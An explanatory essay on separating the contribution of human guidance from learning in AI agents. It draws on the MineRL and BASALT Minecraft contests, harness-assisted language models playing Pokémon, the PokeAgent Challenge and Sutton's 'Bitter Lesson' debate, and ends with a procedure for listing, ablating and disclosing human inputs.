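For 2020, the organisers wrote more detailed rules, which Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, illustrate with examples.

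| Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|
| A bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations | A bonus for approaching things that look like trees |
| A learned controller that switches between policies | A controller that switches when the agent has a certain item |
| Acting on every second frame | A ready-made action such as "walk forward for 2 seconds" |
| Rescaling what the agent observes | A hand-written program that finds edges in the image |

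Everything in the left column would work in many other games. The organisers applied the same principle to starting weights, so a team could use a publicly available network trained on ordinary photographs, but not one trained on Minecraft.

The organisers also made most hard-coding impossible. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how they trained one neural network to turn each action into a list of 64 numbers and another to turn the list back into an action. Training ensured that every action had a list and that almost any list in the permitted range would decode to a valid action. A similar pair of networks scrambled the information about what the agent was carrying. The organisers left only the screen image unscrambled. Nobody could write a rule such as "if you have three logs, make planks", because logs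 and planks no longer had labels. The encoding also changed for the final round.

Many teams responded by *clustering*, which means grouping similar actions from the human recordings and letting the agent choose among the groups. One team couldn't train an agent on the scrambled numbers directly but succeeded with 150 clusters. With fewer clusters, some rare but important actions disappeared. Clustering needs no knowledge of Minecraft and would work for any game with recordings of human play, so in this respect the rules worked as intended.

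The average score of the top nine teams in the final round fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020. The 2020 average includes 72.51 points from a team that the organisers later disqualified for breaking the rules, according to a footnote in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022). Without that team, the average is 8.36. The pandemic may explain some of the fall, because the organisers think it reduced the number of entries.

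*SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that took first place after the disqualification, with a score of 39.55. Mao and colleagues divided the task into five parts, in the order a player needs the items: chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, making a stone pickaxe and searching for iron. Each part had its own agent, and a network trained on human recordings decided which agent should act. The contest banned rules such as switching agents whenever a reward arrives. That rule would also have failed, because the reward for wood comes with the first log and a wooden pickaxe takes at least three.

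This complied with the rules, although people had used their knowledge of Minecraft to work out the five parts. In their report on the 2020 contest, Guss and colleagues acknowledge that entrants still built such knowledge into the structure of their algorithms. They suggest also training each entry on a different game, where a structure designed for Minecraft would not help. This would directly test whether an algorithm is general, which banning certain inputs cannot do.

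### The same contest without the bans

In 2021, the organisers kept the restricted contest and added a track in which teams could use any technique except changing the game itself. Three teams ranked near the top of both.

| Team | Restricted track | Unrestricted track |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 22.97 | 645.55 |
| X3 | 76.97 | 442.38 |
| zhongguodui | 8.84 | 349.97 |

WinOrGoHome's agent obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, the first diamonds in three years of contests. Diamonds contributed about 215 points to its average score per episode. The other 430 came from earlier items, which are worth at most 547 per episode, so the agent usually got most of the way to a diamond. The team had chosen 20 useful actions, masked some of them when they made no sense, and designed a more detailed reward. X3 hard-coded nearly everything except chopping trees.

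Kanervisto and colleagues explain why this division of labour works. Once the agent has the materials, a single if-then rule is enough to craft an item, but a learning agent has trouble with this step because it gets to do it only once per episode. Finding a tree and walking up to it to chop it down is hard to program, and learning worked better for that task.

The gap between the tracks reflects differences in training as well as guidance. WinOrGoHome trained its unrestricted agent on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the limit in the restricted track. Which result is more useful depends on the claim being tested. A score of 645.55 is good evidence that an agent can obtain diamonds, but it is little help in judging whether the agent's algorithm would work in another game. X3's score of 76.97 is more informative on that question.

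### Why BASALT allowed almost everything

A sister contest called BASALT, also set in Minecraft, started in 2021 with nearly the opposite rules. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) set four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen and lead two animals into it, and build a house that matches its village. A short English description of each task reached the agent only through its designers, and the game gave no reward. People watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better.

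Teams could use any method and any kind of human feedback, within limits on computing and on the time people spent giving feedback during training. Shah and colleagues reasoned that nobody restricts how engineers build AI systems in the real world, so a contest about real-world usefulness shouldn't either. The only help they banned was extracting extra information from the simulator. For example, a team could not read from the game's code whether the agent was in a village, even to compute a reward in training, because the real world has no such code.

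Allowing hard-coding made the rules much easier to check, and it was safe because the tasks themselves discouraged hard-coding. It is hard to write a program that recognises a scenic waterfall, and because the final score averaged all four tasks, a trick that worked for waterfalls but not for houses would have a limited effect. The expense shifted from reading code to judging behaviour, and Shah and colleagues estimated the cost of judging at about $100 per entry.

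The two contests set different rules for human input because they had different goals. MineRL was designed to find algorithms that learn efficiently without knowledge of the task, so its rules had to control what people put in. BASALT was designed to find ways to get an agent to do what people want, so human input was the subject of the research.

### Language models playing Pokémon

In 2025, several language models played Pokémon games on live streams, and viewers compared their progress. Each model played through a *harness*, software that describes the game to the model, gives it tools and stores its notes. A harness helps the model at test time rather than during training, but it raises the same question of how much of the progress is due to the model and how much to the help.

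*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares what the harnesses supplied in mid-2025, when they first became popular. Hobbyists and individual developers built these harnesses, which were not official products of the AI companies.

| Set-up | Information besides the screen | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location, walkable squares, state of the team | Route finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files |
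| GPT | Location, state of the team, money, colours of squares | Buttons, a map the model builds itself | Goal list and notepad |
| Gemini | Positions of objects, properties of squares, where it can walk | Route-finding agent, running code, tools the model writes itself | Notepad and map markers |

Small differences in guidance can matter a lot. Claude's route finder could only reach squares visible on the screen, so the model had to find its own way around a long wall. Gemini's could plan a route across any part of a map it had already explored. In spring 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions, but nobody could tell how much of the lead was due to the model.

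Joel Zhang, the independent developer of the Gemini set-up, also changed it during the game. He added the route-finding agent while Gemini was stuck in a maze, and Gemini then solved it. When Gemini began to imagine connections between floors, he edited its instructions to discourage it from planning routes that relied on them. He defended these changes as improvements to Gemini's general reasoning and said he did not provide walkthroughs. He also warned viewers not to treat his stream as proof that Gemini played better than Claude.

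The defence is partly right. A route finder helps in every maze, so it gives away much less than a list of moves. But Zhang added it because of a particular maze, and a developer who keeps adding general tools wherever the model gets stuck will end up with a harness that fits one game. Designers who tune a reward by trial and error fit it to their test runs in the same way. Zhang also once told Gemini directly to stay on one floor and solve its maze, which is a specific hint by any standard. (Gemini left the floor anyway.)

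Inconsistent reporting made the results even harder to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, and an earlier Claude model took 35,000 actions to complete a small part of the game. The projects shared no definition of a step or an action, and all of them paused the game while waiting for the model's output.

### Separating the model from the harness

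Karten and colleagues try to separate the effects of the model and the harness in the PokéAgent Challenge, a contest at NeurIPS 2025 that continues as a public benchmark. They describe each system by what it observes, which tools it has, how its memory works, how it gets feedback on its decisions and whether the model was trained for the task. They can then hold the harness fixed and change the model, or the reverse. The task is to reach and defeat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible, with the game running in real time.

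With the organisers' own harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 and 21 hours, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. With harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code, models had trouble keeping track of their progress. With no harness, they completed almost none of the task. Developers have since released much stronger models, so that last result may be out of date, but it shows that success with a harness can reveal little about the model alone.

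A fixed harness doesn't make the comparison completely neutral. It may suit the models its developers used while building it, and the comparison doesn't credit a model for needing less help. Comparing models under two or three quite different harnesses would show whether the ranking depends on the harness.

The contest set few limits on method, and the fastest entries relied on training. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model divide the task into subgoals and write a simple program for each. A neural network then learned to imitate the programs and improved through reinforcement learning. Heatz finished in 40 minutes, while the fastest entry that used a language model in a harness without such training took 1 hour 29 minutes. Mao and colleagues had divided the diamond task in Minecraft into parts by hand, whereas Heatz left that step to a language model.

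Another team, Deepest, finished in the fewest actions, 649, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. Its agent had a guidebook with advice for each stage, such as which Pokémon to choose at the start for an advantage over the gym leader, and pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise. The agent saw no hidden information about the game, and the team describes it as fully autonomous. This help is reasonable for a fast run, since a human speedrunner would use a guide too, but not for a test of whether a model can figure out an unfamiliar game.

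ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, was designed for that second kind of test. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by trying things. At launch, its organisers listed systems with harnesses built for these games separately from the main leaderboard. MineRL made the same division between its two tracks in 2021, for the same reason.

### The bitter lesson

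Some researchers object to human guidance on principle. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress eventually stalls and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use more computing power, mainly search and learning. His examples include chess, where programs that searched deeply beat those based on human understanding of the game, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

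The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that the successes Sutton cites also depended on human ingenuity. Networks that recognise images work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the networks' structure and collect their training data. Brooks argued that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution uses, including computing power and energy, and that computing power will not keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

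Each side has evidence. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without training on human games, as Sutton would predict, but it had the built-in structure that Marcus listed, which supports Brooks's view. Hessel and colleagues found that learned settings did better on new tasks, but clipping rewards still worked best on Atari.

The MineRL results can't settle whether Sutton is right. His claim is about what happens as computing power grows, but the restricted track limited computing to a few days on a single graphics processor. One would expect human knowledge to help under that limit, and Sutton agrees that it helps in the short run. The unrestricted winner used far more human knowledge and far more computing, so its result can't separate the effects of the two.

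Language models are the hardest case for both sides because they depend on enormous computing power and fairly general learning methods, but also on a huge amount of human text. Even R1-Zero started from a model trained on human writing. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said it was debatable whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

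In 2026, two of the people behind these ideas, David Silver and Sutton, are working on agents that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded the company Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton has Oak Lab. Their approach is bold because most of what people want from AI lacks the exact rules and clear winner that Go has. The strongest models available still begin by training on human text.

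The long run may not matter much to someone designing a particular system. A company that needs a working robot next year can reasonably use knowledge that will be obsolete in ten years. The more useful point in the debate is that human inputs differ greatly in how many tasks they help with. The human design that lets a network recognise an object anywhere in an image has helped with thousands of tasks, whereas a human-supplied rule for crafting a wooden pickaxe helps with one.

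### A procedure for deciding

These cases suggest five steps for a designer who has to decide which help to keep.

1. State the claim. It should specify the tasks it covers and whether the same help will be available in use.
2. List every human input. These include the reward, the starting weights, the demonstrations, the limits on actions and observations, the text of the prompt and any harness. Routine settings, such as how often the agent acts, belong on the list too.
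3. Estimate the cost and reach of each input. The cost is the work that people would have to repeat for a new task, and the reach is the range of tasks in which the input would help without changes.
4. Ablate the inputs, which means removing them and measuring what happens.
5. Disclose the list and the results along with the claim.

WinOrGoHome's unrestricted Minecraft agent makes a good example because the team described what went into it. Suppose the claim is that the agent can obtain diamonds in worlds it has never seen. The list of inputs might look like this, with rough estimates of cost and reach:

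| Input | Work for a new game | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers' rewards for twelve items | List the items and set their values | Minecraft tasks that need those items |
| The team's additional rewards | Design new ones | Minecraft |
| 20 chosen actions, with masks | Choose new ones and write new masks | Minecraft |
| A count of every item collected so far | Connect it to the new game | Games in which players collect things |
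| Acting on every fourth frame | Check that the setting still works | Most video games |
| The learning algorithm and network | Little or none | Many kinds of task |

None of these inputs undermines the claim as stated, because the agent would have the same actions and masks whenever anyone used it, and the test worlds were new. But because of the inputs in the first three rows, the method can't be called general, at least until someone tries it in another game without them.

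Ablation takes the most computing time because each input that the team wanted to remove before training would need another run. Minecraft runs at no more than 300 steps per second in this software, so a training run of 2.5 billion frames would take at least 96 days with one copy of the game, or about a day with 100 copies. The team could therefore start by switching off the masks in the finished agent, which needs no training. It could then retrain without the rewards it added, and then without the 20 chosen actions.

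Removing one input at a time can be misleading if two of them have similar effects. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes with both the masks and the additional rewards, in 58% with either one alone and in 5% with neither. Removing either one lowers the success rate by only two percentage points, so each looks almost useless, but the agent needs at least one of them. A run without any of the task-specific inputs is therefore worth adding.

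To separate the effect of guidance from that of longer training, the team could also train the same agent, with all its guidance, for only 8 million steps. If it still scored far more than the best restricted entry's 77 points, guidance would explain most of the gap between the tracks. If it scored only about 77, the extra training would be essential, though the guidance might be too.

Finally, the team would publish a statement such as "In our best submission, the agent obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 new worlds. It trained on 2.5 billion frames, with actions, masks and rewards that we designed for Minecraft. We have not tested the method on other games." The words "best submission" matter because the contest counted each team's highest score. WinOrGoHome's best score was 645.55, but the team reports only that its final model averaged above 560.
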